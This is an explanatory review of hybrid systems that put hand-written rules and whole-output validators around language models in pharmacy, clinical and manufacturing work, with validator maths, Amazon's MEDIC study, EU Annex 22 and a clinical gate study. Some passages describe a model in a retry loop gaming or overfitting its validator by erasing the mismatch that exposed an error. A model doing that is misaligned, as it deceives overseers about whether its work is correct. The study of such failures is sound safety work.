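# Hand-Written Rules and Whole-Output Validators Alongside Language Models in High-Stakes Work

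## The claim, and how rules and validators work

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. In ordinary use it picks each piece partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. This inconsistency matters a great deal in medicine, law, finance and engineering, and many people who build systems for those fields put other software around the model. Some of this software is rules, which are conditions that people write and a computer runs as code, with the same result every time for the same input. Other software acts as validators, which are programs outside the model that accept or reject its output. In a hybrid system, a language model shares the task with such rules or validators.

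Suppose a model turns a doctor's prescription into a pharmacy label: amoxicillin 500 mg capsules, one capsule three times a day for 7 days, supply 14 capsules. A field check is a validator that tests one value or statement at a time. It can test whether amoxicillin comes in 500 mg capsules, whether three doses a day is within the permitted range, whether 7 days is a plausible course, and whether 14 is a whole number below some ceiling. The label passes all of these tests. A whole-output validator, which some engineers call a "holistic validator", tests whether all the parts of the output are consistent with each other. The label fails this test because one capsule three times a day for 7 days requires 21 capsules, and the label supplies only 14.

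The arithmetic doesn't show which number is wrong. If the doctor wrote "twice a day", 14 is right and the frequency is wrong. But if the model had written "three times a day" and "21 capsules" for that same prescription, the label would be consistent and still wrong. A validator can catch that error only by comparing the label with the prescription. The errors it can find therefore depend on its specification (the written statement of what counts as correct) and on the other records it can access.

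Sound parts are a weaker guarantee of a sound whole as the output gets longer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, surveyed methods for multi-step tasks and put the point as a formula. Write $e_t$ for the error after step $t$. Then, roughly,

$$e_{t+1} = J_t\, e_t + \varepsilon_t$$

where $J_t$ measures how strongly a step carries old errors forward and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error that the step adds by itself. If $J_t$ is below 1 in size, early mistakes fade. If it is above 1 they can grow, even though every step looks reasonable given the one before. Cai and colleagues offer this as a way of thinking about such tasks and did not measure it. But it does explain why a check on each step in isolation can miss a bad result: at best it catches the newly added error.

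### Two versions of the claim

People who favour hybrid systems make two claims, which they sometimes conflate. The modest claim is that rules and validators are useful for some tasks, and a single careful measurement is enough to support it. The ambitious claim is that rules are necessary for reliable expert work however good models become. Comparisons with present models can't prove this, because it also covers models nobody has built yet. But finding a field of expert work where a model alone is as reliable as a hybrid system would count heavily against it.

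The ambitious claim depends on what "reliable" means. If it means "rarely wrong", the claim is a forecast about error rates and could easily fail. It could also mean that somebody can show, before acting on an output, why that output meets the requirements. A low error rate isn't enough for that, since a model that errs once in 100,000 answers still supplies no proof that a particular answer meets them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue from the University of St. Gallen, divides the work on this basis, giving the model perception, language and ambiguity, and giving rules "whatever must be guaranteed, audited or explained". It also reports cases in which a model alone did as well as the hybrid or better, so greater accuracy can't justify the hybrid in every case.

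The best-known argument against relying on hand-written rules is Sutton's (2019). *The Bitter Lesson* reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "by a large margin". With a fixed amount of computing power, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more of it becomes available. Methods that can use the extra computation then overtake those that rely on built-in human knowledge. On this view, a hand-written rule is useful only until a better model is available.

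The history behind that argument is that of expert systems, programs that held specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Researchers and companies built them in the 1970s and 1980s. Stanford's MYCIN used several hundred rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections, and Digital Equipment Corporation's XCON used thousands to configure computer orders. These systems ran on a rule engine, a program that applies rules to facts to derive conclusions. They were exact and could list the rules behind any conclusion. They were also expensive, because someone had to interview the specialists, write down what they knew and rewrite it whenever the products or the medicine changed. And they failed on cases their writers had not foreseen, giving no answer if no rule fitted and a wrong answer, without warning, if a rule fitted by accident.

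Researchers have recently found something like Sutton's pattern in harnesses, the programs that steer language models through their work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning engineering. With strong models, hand-designed search trees, planner-executor splits and coordination among several workers had "a poor and often negative return". A stronger model in a plain loop tended to match the gains that a specialised harness gave a weaker model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) gives mixed evidence. Over 72 runs, accuracy rose with the share of items that deterministic code and rules handled (a correlation of 0.72), but stronger models left less to correct, and added rules could break answers that were already right.

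Search trees and planner splits organise the model's work but don't check the finished result. Sutton's argument doesn't address that check either, because it is about how a program acquires skill. Chess programs got most of their strength from search and learning, but better play has never removed the need for the short, hand-written code that rejects illegal moves. A follower of Sutton can answer that chess has complete rules and medicine doesn't. A pharmacy can write down part of what makes a label right, but the rest is judgement, where the model may well come to do better than anything people can specify. This answer seems fair, and it means the dispute has to be settled field by field, according to how much of what makes an output correct people can write down.

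### Four ways to combine the parts

Handschuh and colleagues list thirteen ways to combine a model with rules, mostly drawn from applications of their own rule engine, FrameX. Four are basic enough to describe at length, with the pharmacy label as the running example.

**The model proposes facts, and rules decide whether to accept them.** The model reads the prescription and proposes the drug, strength, frequency and number of days. In FrameX, each proposed fact comes with a quotation, and a program checks whether the quotation appears word for word in the document and contains the proposed value. A rule then accepts or rejects the fact, without counting the model's own confidence as evidence. Rules alone then compute the 14 capsules and fill in the label. The reading step is the weak spot, because a genuine quotation can come from last year's prescription in the same file.

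**The model answers and a validator checks.** The model writes the whole label, and the validator passes or blocks it. A blocked or doubtful label goes to a pharmacist, a step engineers call a handoff. Handschuh and colleagues call this pattern "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", and in their version a rule can also narrow a proposal instead of refusing it. A team can add a validator to an existing system without changing the model, but the validator won't catch errors that its specification doesn't cover.

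**The validator returns its errors and the model retries.** The model receives the message that one capsule three times a day for 7 days makes 21, not 14, and writes a new label. If the real mistake was the frequency, the model may still change the 14 to 21. The label then passes, but it is worse than before because the mismatch that revealed the error is gone. Cai and colleagues warn more generally that a system can exploit or overfit its validator. Still, enforcing a check can be more effective than describing it to the model. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), a paper on software development, a policy had no benefit when given to the model as an instruction, but a large one when enforced through a loop of checking and retrying.

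Handschuh and colleagues limit the number of retries and distinguish four outcomes: a failed model call, a reply in the wrong format, an unclear judgement, and a question that the known facts don't answer. The distinction matters in practice because a retry may well fix a bad format but cannot supply a patient's weight that nobody recorded.

**The model drafts rules and a person adopts them.** Formalisation, which means turning ordinary language into rules or logic that a program can run, was the laborious part of building expert systems. Here the model reads a policy and drafts the rules. A program runs the draft on test cases and lists those that newly pass or fail, and a person then adopts the draft or sends it back. Once the rules are in use, the model may have no part in individual decisions.

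This last arrangement is also the basis for a reply to Sutton. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that the representation used in hand-written formal knowledge was sound, but that the approach lost because every grammar rule and dictionary entry required a trained linguist, which didn't scale. If a language model now writes the entries and a formal engine verifies them, the paper argues, both halves improve with more computation. The reply deals well with the labour of writing rules, but it is less convincing on correctness, because a formal engine can verify that conclusions follow from the rules but can't verify that the rules match the world. In the project itself, a person still set the direction and judged the quality. A mistake in an adopted rule also affects every case to which the rule applies.

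Some systems pass the logical part of the work to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If it is given the conditions "quantity = capsules per dose × doses per day × days", "1 capsule per dose", "3 doses per day", "7 days" and "quantity = 14", it reports that they cannot all be true. A solver can also test whether an answer follows from a written policy. The system gives the solver the policy and the opposite of the answer, and if those cannot all be true together, the answer follows. The solver checks only the formulas it is given, so if the translation into formulas turned "up to three times a day" into "exactly three times a day", it will reason correctly from a condition that was not in the original text.

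### How much a gate can add

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's output is right. The validator passes a right output with probability $r$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. Then a share $pr$ of all outputs is right and passes, and a share $(1-p)f$ is wrong and passes anyway. Together these are everything the user gets to see. Precision, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is therefore

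$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Here $r$ is the validator's recall, the share of correct outputs that it accepts. A correct output that it blocks is a false rejection, and a wrong output that it lets through is a false acceptance. Take a validator with $r = 0.95$ and $f = 0.20$, and run 10,000 outputs through it from models of different quality:

| Model right ($p$) | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, blocked | Wrong, blocked | Precision |
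|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2,850 | 1,400 | 150 | 5,600 | 67.1% |
| 0.90 | 8,550 | 200 | 450 | 800 | 97.7% |
| 0.99 | 9,405 | 20 | 495 | 80 | 99.8% |

With the weak model, a third of what gets through is wrong, although the validator stops four errors in five. Dividing the right acceptances by the wrong ones shows why:

$$\frac{\text{right accepted}}{\text{wrong accepted}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

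The validator multiplies the odds of a correct output by $r/f$, here 4.75, whatever the model. Reaching 99% precision would require lowering $f$ to about 8.6% with the 90% model and about 0.4% with the 30% model. So a validator is a poor substitute for a decent model unless it almost never lets an error through.

The bottom row matters more for the ambitious claim. The gate blocks 495 correct outputs to stop 80 wrong ones, and somebody has to look at all 575. That may be worthwhile if a wrong output can kill a patient. The calculation also assumes that $r$ and $f$ stay constant as the model improves, which is doubtful, since a better model probably stops making the easily detected mistakes first. If the remaining errors are subtle and $f$ rises to 0.80, the gate raises precision only from 99.0% to about 99.2% and still blocks the 495 correct outputs. People have to measure whether $f$ rises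 like this for each validator and each new model.

### Why "deterministic" does not mean "correct"

A program is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output, whether or not that output is correct. A rule with a mistyped dose limit applies the wrong limit every time it runs. A deterministic validator with $f = 0.20$ always passes a fifth of wrong outputs and always blocks the rest, so running it again on the same output gives the same result.

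Engineers can also make a language model far more repeatable by having it always choose the most likely next piece of text. FrameX goes further and stores each answer, then replays it when the identical request comes back. This helps with audits because an inspector can reproduce the whole run, but it also means that wrong answers are repeated. Cai and colleagues make a similar statistical point that sampling a model many times reduces random scatter but may leave a shared, systematic error unchanged.

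A case from a medicines manufacturer shows how harmful a consistent error can be. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026), the compliance adviser Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool graded the risk of deviations from approved procedure. Each grade looked plausible, and the quality team approved them all. Months later, a periodic review compared the sites and found that one had never received a grade above medium. The model had been trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When words such as "sterile" were missing, the tool graded the event low or medium, even though some of those events were high risk. The review found the error because it examined the whole set of grades, which is a whole-output test applied to a dataset, whereas checking grades one at a time had little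 chance of finding it.

### Annex 22: a regulator's version of the strong claim

European medicines regulators have proposed official guidance that is close to the ambitious claim. The proposed guidance, Annex 22, would join the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), which medicine factories have to follow. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* (2025), an inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted it with PIC/S, an international scheme for cooperation among medicines inspectorates.

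PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* (2025) covers models that learned from data and that factories use in "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such a model must be static, so it doesn't keep learning in use, and deterministic, so identical inputs give identical outputs. Models that might answer the same input differently "should not be used in critical GMP applications", and the draft explicitly includes generative AI and large language models in that group. Factories may use them in non-critical work, with qualified staff always responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable.

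The draft does not strictly require hand-written rules, since a frozen image classifier without any can qualify. It makes no exception for validators, so a language model cannot qualify even with an excellent one checking its output. A deterministic model must also perform at least as well as the process it replaces, on test data that played no part in its training. Where the model's confidence is very low, the factory should consider having it return "undecided", which amounts to a handoff.

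The ban is not in force. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. In February, EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments and expected a final document by the end of the year. By June, the *Final Minutes* (2026) of an EMA data steering group listed publication for early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft in November 2026.

Industry objected most to the scope. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the regulators to allow probabilistic models, including language models, where a manufacturer evaluates them rigorously and justifies the risk. It said that the split between critical and non-critical was too crude because risk comes in degrees, and that the draft never explains what "direct impact" means. It also opposed wording that could require human review of every output, and preferred automated monitoring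 that sends only anomalies to an expert.

The drafters themselves have doubts about human review. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarised a talk by Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector whose team is revising the annex; the summary is not an official position. The argument for excluding language models was that they state false things confidently and tend to answer when they should say they don't know. The group was weighing whether to keep the ban, allow the models under human oversight, or allow them with technical guardrails. Human oversight weakens when the system is usually right, because people grow less vigilant. In the formula, a human reviewer's $f$ rises with the model's $p$.

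Dropping the ban might change less than its opponents hope. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, notes that other clauses conflict with the use of language models anyway. A manufacturer can hardly prove that its test data are independent of a training corpus it has never seen, and the probabilities a language model assigns to its words don't measure whether a statement is true.

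Regulators are considering a different approach. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, said the drafters had to decide whether the text could move away from testing whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic and towards considering its impact and ways to reduce its risks. EMA held an expert workshop on the issue on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop notice included how reliably guardrails can prevent or detect fabricated data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

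## Medication directions at an online pharmacy

Amazon Pharmacy, an online pharmacy in the United States, has measured the effect of guardrails on a task similar to the amoxicillin label example. Prescriptions arrive in the prescriber's shorthand. A technician retypes each one as a direction the patient can follow, and a pharmacist checks the result before the medicine goes out. Even a small retyping error can be dangerous, and a patient may die if "once weekly" becomes "once daily" for methotrexate.

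*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) describes MEDIC ("medication direction copilot"), a hybrid system that suggests a direction to the technician. Its authors include employees of Amazon, which supplied the prescriptions and ran the pharmacy where the test took place. The main measure was the near-miss, an error that the pharmacist catches and sends back for correction before it reaches the patient.

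### One prescription through three stages

Take a prescription for a tablet that reads "1 tab po qd for pain".

**Rules normalise the text.** Hundreds of rules, written with pharmacists' knowledge, replace abbreviations, jargon and typing errors one pattern at a time. The text becomes "one tablet by mouth once daily for pain".

DistilBERT, a small language model, extracts the parts of each direction, labeling "one tablet" as the dose, "by mouth" as the route, "once daily" as the frequency and "for pain" as the reason. It labels existing words and doesn't generate text, so it can mislabel a dose but can't invent one. The team trained it to extract what the prescriber wrote, including mistakes, and left any correction to the next stage.

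**Rules assemble the direction.** For each drug, a medicine catalogue lists the parts a direction needs and the expected values for some of them. In this example, the catalogue supplies the missing verb, "take", and the program puts the parts in a fixed order to produce "Take one tablet by mouth once daily for pain."

Specialists labelled about 1,000 real directions to train the extraction model, and a program recombined the parts of those directions into 10,000 synthetic ones. On another 10,000 synthetic directions, the model mislabelled 6 of 160,484 parts. This result is weak evidence of how well the model handles real prescriptions, because the same method produced the training and test directions.

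MEDIC makes no suggestion if any of these five conditions holds:

1. An extracted part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet that the patient should "take".
2. The model has found several values for one part, as in "one tablet in the morning and two before bedtime".
3. The direction has a dose but no verb, and the drug requires one.
4. The direction has no frequency.
5. The direction has no dose, and the drug is a tablet or capsule.

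Together these conditions stopped MEDIC on about 20% of prescriptions, leaving the technician to type the direction without help. Amazon rounded that share to the nearest multiple of 20% for confidentiality, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Pais and colleagues stress the catalogue's role in these stops.

The third and fifth conditions test whether the parts fit together, so they are a modest kind of whole-output check. But none of the five compares the finished direction with the prescription. If a faulty normalising rule turned an abbreviation for "weekly" into "daily", the direction would still have one verb, one dose, one route and one frequency, and it would pass unless the catalogue listed a frequency for that drug.

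A second function of MEDIC does make that comparison, but for directions typed by a technician. It extracts the parts of both the prescription and the typed direction and warns the technician if they differ. On 795 past near-misses, it flagged 95.1% of the errors. Every case in that test contained an error, so the test could not measure how often the function raises false alarms. Pais and colleagues also acknowledge that it performed differently in live use.

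### The review of 1,200 prescriptions

Pais and colleagues compared MEDIC with two systems that write the whole direction without added rules. One was T5, an older text-to-text model, which the team fine-tuned (trained further) on 1.5 million prescribers' directions, each paired with the version pharmacists had approved. The other was Claude 2.1, a general model that Anthropic released in 2023. The team gave it instructions and up to ten worked examples.

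The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than MEDIC on standard measures of text similarity. These scores are a poor guide to safety, since "every 4 hours" and "every 12 hours" are nearly the same text. So reviewers manually checked 1,200 prescriptions and counted the suggestions that would have led to a near-miss if a technician had used them. Compared with MEDIC, the fine-tuned model produced 1.51 times as many (95% interval 1.03 to 2.31) and the best version of Claude produced 4.38 times as many (3.13 to 6.64).

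The first of those figures looks like a win for rules over a model with far more training data. But Pais and colleagues also compared the two on only the prescriptions where MEDIC's conditions let it answer, roughly 80% of the total. There the ratio was 0.58 (0.33 to 0.92), so the fine-tuned model produced 42% fewer near-misses than MEDIC. Setting MEDIC's near-misses at 100 makes it easier to see what happened:

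| System | Where MEDIC answers (about 80%) | Where MEDIC stops (about 20%) | All prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIC | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Fine-tuned model | 58 | 93 | 151 |
| Fine-tuned model, silent where MEDIC stops | 58 | 0 | 58 |

The 93 comes from subtraction, and the last row was calculated rather than measured in an experiment. About 62% of the fine-tuned model's near-misses occurred on the roughly one-fifth of prescriptions where MEDIC made no suggestion and so had no near-misses. MEDIC's whole advantage over the fine-tuned model came from making no suggestion on hard cases.

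The fine-tuned model could not easily have identified the hard cases by itself. Pais and colleagues found that its confidence score was misleadingly high on those cases, so a cut-off on that score would not have picked them out. The five conditions were crude, but they identified the hard cases well enough to be useful.

This supports the modest claim about rules quite strongly, but the valuable rules were the stop conditions. The rest of the pipeline, with its small extraction model and hand-written assembly, did worse than a model fine-tuned on 1.5 million examples, as Sutton would have predicted. When fine-tuned on only 100 examples, however, the model scored below the output of MEDIC's first-stage rules alone. If the last row of the table is roughly right, the best design available to Amazon was the model fine-tuned on all 1.5 million examples with MEDIC's stop conditions, a combination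 the paper doesn't evaluate.

The 1.51 also calls for some caution because its interval only just excludes 1. The difference between the two systems was not statistically significant for near-misses involving dose or frequency, which are the most likely to harm someone, or for those that pharmacists rated clinically severe, which were rare for both systems. So there is little evidence that stopping prevented the most dangerous errors in particular.

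Claude had 4.36 times as many severe near-misses as MEDIC (1.44 to 14.0) even on the prescriptions that MEDIC answered, so refusals don't explain Claude's result in the same way. One of Claude's suggestions added a bedtime dose of insulin that could have been lethal. Mohsen Bayati, a co-author, explained in Stanford's *AI ‘copilot’ reduces prescription errors that put patients at risk* (2025) that training barely penalises a model for a small change such as replacing "weekly" with "daily".

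The comparison put Claude at a disadvantage, though. Its prompt included the prescriber's direction but not the drug's catalogue entry, which MEDIC had. Claude was also instructed to return only the suggested direction, which left it no permitted way to decline. In a separate test on a few made-up prescriptions, Pais and colleagues added the catalogue details to the prompts for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. All three improved but still struggled with the hardest examples. Some of the 4.38 probably reflects the missing catalogue details and the missing option to decline, both of which engineers can fix without putting rules around the output.

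### The price of a refusal

A system can avoid near-misses by never answering, so an error count means little without the share of cases answered. The review counted zero near-misses whenever the system stopped without producing directions, but in the pharmacy a technician still has to type them, and technicians also make mistakes.

Let $m$ be MEDIC's near-miss rate on the prescriptions it answers, and $h$ the technicians' rate on those it leaves to them. With an 80/20 split, and if technicians accept MEDIC's suggestions unchanged, the near-miss rate for the whole workflow is

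$$0.8m + 0.2h$$

The fine-tuned model's error rate over all prescriptions is $1.51 \times 0.8m \approx 1.21m$, so MEDIC's workflow is better only if $h$, the error rate of unaided technicians on the hard prescriptions, is below about $2.04m$. The fine-tuned model's error rate on those prescriptions is about $3.7m$, so the technicians would have to make at most about 55% as many errors as the model. They may well do so, but Pais and colleagues don't report $h$.

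They also published ratios instead of counts, again for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell how many rejections were false. If the fine-tuned model was wrong on one hard prescription in ten, then nine stops in ten blocked a correct suggestion. If it was wrong on half of the hard prescriptions, the stops look well worth making.

### The test in the live pharmacy

After the review, Amazon used MEDIC in its working pharmacy for an experimental period, and near-misses involving directions fell by 33% (95% interval 26% to 40%). This result from live use is better evidence than most of the field has. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies of language models in drug safety and found that most were retrospective, benchmark-based or proof-of-concept.

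The study was a before-and-after comparison. Amazon didn't randomly assign prescriptions to the old and new systems, so other changes between the two periods, such as in staff or the mix of prescriptions, could account for some of the drop. Pais and colleagues acknowledge the limits of such studies.

MEDIC replaced an older Amazon system that already combined rules with machine learning, so the 33% is the difference between two hybrids and doesn't isolate the effect of the rules. Amazon also tested the suggestions and the warnings to technicians together. During the test, specialists reviewed rejected and heavily edited suggestions and used them to update the catalogue and the training data. Testing the rules would have meant running the same model with and without the stop conditions over the same weeks.

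The live result differs from the review in that MEDIC's coverage, the share of prescriptions for which it made a suggestion, was 18.3% higher than the old system's. Technicians also adopted 28.5% more of the suggestions and made 44.3% fewer edits to those they adopted. MEDIC withheld suggestions less often than the old system, so more frequent refusals can't explain its better results. Better suggestions, the new warnings or the human feedback must have contributed, but the study can't separate their effects.

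Near-misses are also an awkward measure in live use, because the count depends on the pharmacists as well as on the errors:

$$\text{near-misses} = \text{errors reaching the pharmacist} \times \text{share the pharmacist catches}$$

If the number of errors stayed the same but pharmacists caught 60% of them instead of 90%, near-misses would fall by a third and four times as many errors would reach patients. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened. But the loss of vigilance that worried Annex 22's drafters could cause it, and Pais and colleagues had no direct feedback from patients to rule it out. The manual review doesn't have this problem, since reviewers examined every suggestion. Westbrook, Wabe and Raban (2024) argued in *Using AI to improve medication safety*, a comment in the same journal, that reducing medication errors for patients would require more than translating prescriptions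 into plain English.

### Newer models on similar tasks

Many generations of models have followed Claude 2.1, so the 4.38 figure doesn't show how a current model would do. Amazon's prescriptions are not public, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the review. Researchers have tested somewhat newer models on closely related tasks, but these too are well behind today's.

Haaker, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure*, compared how well OpenAI's GPT-4o and RxSig, a rule-based program that one of them had written, worked out daily doses from directions at a Utah health system. RxSig matches text patterns and marks a direction as uncertain if any number other than a date is left over, which is a good way to check that the reading accounts for every number in the text. On the test set, RxSig got 6,845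 directions right and 71 wrong. GPT-4o got 206 more right (7,051) but also 108 more wrong (179). In one error, GPT-4o read "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg)" as 25 mg a day, half the real dose.

Haaker and colleagues preferred RxSig for clinical use, since a doctor can look up a missing dose but may act on a wrong one. RxSig was wrong on about 1.0% of the doses it gave and GPT-4o on about 2.5%. Some of that gap may exist only because RxSig skipped the harder directions. The counts don't show GPT-4o's error rate on just the directions that RxSig answered, and that kind of comparison changed the assessment of MEDIC.

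They also suggested giving the directions that rules can't parse to a language model. Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Posology Structuration*, tried something similar on French dosage instructions. Their company, Posos, already had a system much like MEDIC, with a small extraction model and hand-written assembly rules. It got 85% of instructions completely right, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash got 73% with careful prompting and 84% after fine-tuning. A hybrid combined the two systems. When a separately trained confidence score for the older system fell below 0.8, the hybrid also ran Gemini and kept whichever answer scored higher. The hybrid got 91% right, partly because the two systems made different errors. The older system missed phrases such as "si besoin" (if needed), while Gemini read two capsules "morning and evening" as two capsules once a day. The test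 set had only 129 items, so the gain over the older system amounts to about eight instructions. Still, the result shows that a stop can also be used to run a second system before calling a person.

Some results are more favourable to language models. In *AgentDose* (2025), which computed steroid doses from patient records, a language-model agent produced usable results for many more treatment episodes than a rule-based parser and had a lower average dose error, but a smaller share of its episodes overlapped with the reference data. A conference session, NCPDP's *Leveraging Large Language Models to Standardize Prescription Directions for Enhanced Healthcare Interoperability* (2025), reported that ChatGPT-4 was 99% accurate in converting free-text directions to a standard format. RxSig was about as accurate on the doses it gave, though its task was different.

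Rules can also fill in missing information instead of stopping the process. In *Customizing Open-Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction across Heterogeneous EHR Systems*, Fei, Turali and colleagues (2025) used freely available models to extract quantities and durations from opioid-treatment prescriptions at five clinics. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, produced a usable record in 93.4% of cases, and 93.0% of those matched the human annotation exactly, so about 87% of all records were correct. After reviewing errors with experts, the team added unit checks because models had read entries such as "250 g" as 250 tablets a day. Where the daily quantity was missing, they inserted the typical value for that drug. That may be reasonable for statistics on thousands of patients, but on a pharmacy label it would be a guess about one patient. A missing frequency is one of the reasons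 MEDIC stops.

Their cross-field check was also weak. It required the total quantity to be at least the daily quantity, so the faulty amoxicillin label, with 14 capsules in total and three a day, would pass.

General models may now need the least help with the checks that are easiest to write as rules. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* tested five models on questions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. All five satisfactorily spotted unsuitable dosage forms and routes, which are the kind of conflict MEDIC finds with its catalogue. They missed many errors in complex prescriptions, especially in paediatrics and oncology, where a short list of rules wouldn't help much either.

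CVS Health already uses open-source language models, trained for the task, to interpret directions that its older rule-based systems could not process. Separate software calculates how long the supply will last. Chain Store Age's *CVS Health embeds AI into pharmacy dispensing* reports faster dispensing at the company, which has about 9,000 pharmacies, but gives no error rates. AWS's later *Amazon Pharmacy Improved Prescription Processing Time by 90% with Gen AI* describes models that extract the parts of a prescription and pharmacists who verify the answers. It reports the time saved but not the number of near-misses.

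## Five rule checks around clinical language models

MEDIC's stop conditions worked because a medicine catalogue lists what the directions for each drug must include. No such catalogue exists for open medical questions, so rules around a general clinical assistant mostly have to test something other than the medical content. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a preprint from Duke University, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) put the same 15 fixed rules around five language models and measured what got through.

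The rules depend on a "safety card" that the model fills in with each answer. The card has seven fields. One classifies the answer on a scale from A0 to A7, where A2 is general education, A6 is a treatment recommendation and A7 is a diagnosis. The others give the model's confidence, any required information that is missing, whether the patient should seek care, risk flags, the tools the model used (such as a look-up in the patient's record), and the patient identifier it used with them. Fourteen of the fifteen rules, in five groups called gates, test the card and the answer. The other rule limits retries.

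### What each gate stops

Suppose a patient who takes blood-pressure tablets tells a hospital's assistant that she feels dizzy.

The schema gate checks whether the card is complete and in the right format. It sends back a card that has no confidence field, even if the answer is sensible.

The authority gate limits what the model may tell different users. The model may not give patients any diagnoses or treatment recommendations. Since the model labels its own answers, another rule searches the text for doses, prescribing language and definite diagnoses. An answer labelled "general education" fails if it tells the patient to take 5 mg of amlodipine. An answer labelled as advice to seek care must contain one of 14 listed phrases, so one that says only "keep an eye on it" fails.

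The completeness gate deals with missing or doubtful information. Say a doctor asks about the same patient, and the model recommends halving the dose while listing her latest kidney test as missing. The gate blocks the answer because a treatment recommendation must not have gaps in its required information. But the gate relies on the model to report those gaps. If the model doesn't list the kidney test as missing, the card looks complete and the answer passes. A narrower tool can avoid this problem. *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework* describes an assistant for anaemia in dialysis patients that gives no recommendation unless it has six named values, including haemoglobin, ferritin and the current drug dose. People can write that list in advance because the treatment protocol needs the same six values every time.

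The tool gate compares the patient identifier on the card with that of the patient whose session is open. If the model looked up another patient's record, the gate blocks the answer and allows no retry, because an action on the wrong patient may be irreversible. The gate also requires every diagnosis or treatment recommendation to have at least one source retrieved with a tool.

The fifth gate, which Wu and colleagues call "metamorphic", compares answers to two versions of one case. If removing the patient's blood-pressure readings makes the second answer more specific than the first, the gate flags it, since less information shouldn't produce more precise advice. Similar rules apply when the second version adds a contradiction or moves the conversation to the patient's channel. The gate can't check the answer to an ordinary patient question unless there is a second version to compare.

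Most of these rules test whether the answer, the card and the situation fit together, so they are a kind of whole-output check. None of them tests whether amlodipine is the right drug.

When an answer breaks a rule that allows repair, the program collects the repair instructions for every broken rule and sends them to the model, which tries again. After two failed attempts, the case is escalated to a clinician. Wu and colleagues also tried "structured recovery prompts", which guide the model towards a correctly formatted card.

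### Results with and without handoff

The five models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Meditron 7B (a medical model), Gemma 4 E4B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first four are small models that can run on local hardware, and none of the five is close to today's best. Each answered two sets of 200 scenarios. For the first set, experts wrote ten cases for each of eight kinds of harm, such as missed emergencies and medication errors, and GPT-5.2 expanded them into variants. The second set came from real hospital records.

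Wu and colleagues scored every supervised run in two ways. With handoff on, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced any blocked or escalated answer. With handoff off, they scored the original answer as if the user had received it. No clinician took over any cases in these runs. Wu and colleagues present the second mode as an engineering test, not a model of real autonomous use.

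These are the results on the synthetic set with repair and recovery prompts:

| Model | Violations with no rules | Blocked | Escalated | Violations reaching user, handoff on | Violations reaching user, handoff off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65.0% | 30.0% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 35.0% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 0% | 19.0% | 3.5% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
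| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

According to the abstract, at most 6% of any model's outputs reached the user with a violation when handoff was used. The highest such figure in the published tables is 4%. Without handoff, the abstract gives a range of 0 to 50%, but that upper limit holds only with the recovery prompts; without them, Qwen's rate was 61% to 82%.

Achieving the low rates with handoff meant withholding far more answers from weak models than from strong ones. The rules withheld nearly half of Qwen's answers even with recovery prompts, and 81% when they could only block, which would leave a hospital's staff to handle most questions themselves. For Sonnet and Gemma, with repair, the rules withheld between 0.5% and 5% of answers across the two sets.

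The last column of the table adds less information than it seems to. Almost every withheld answer still breaks a rule, so switching off the handoff counts roughly the same answers as violations instead of refusals. Qwen had 48.5% of its answers withheld with the handoff on and 49.5% in violation with it off. For Llama, both figures were 35.0%.

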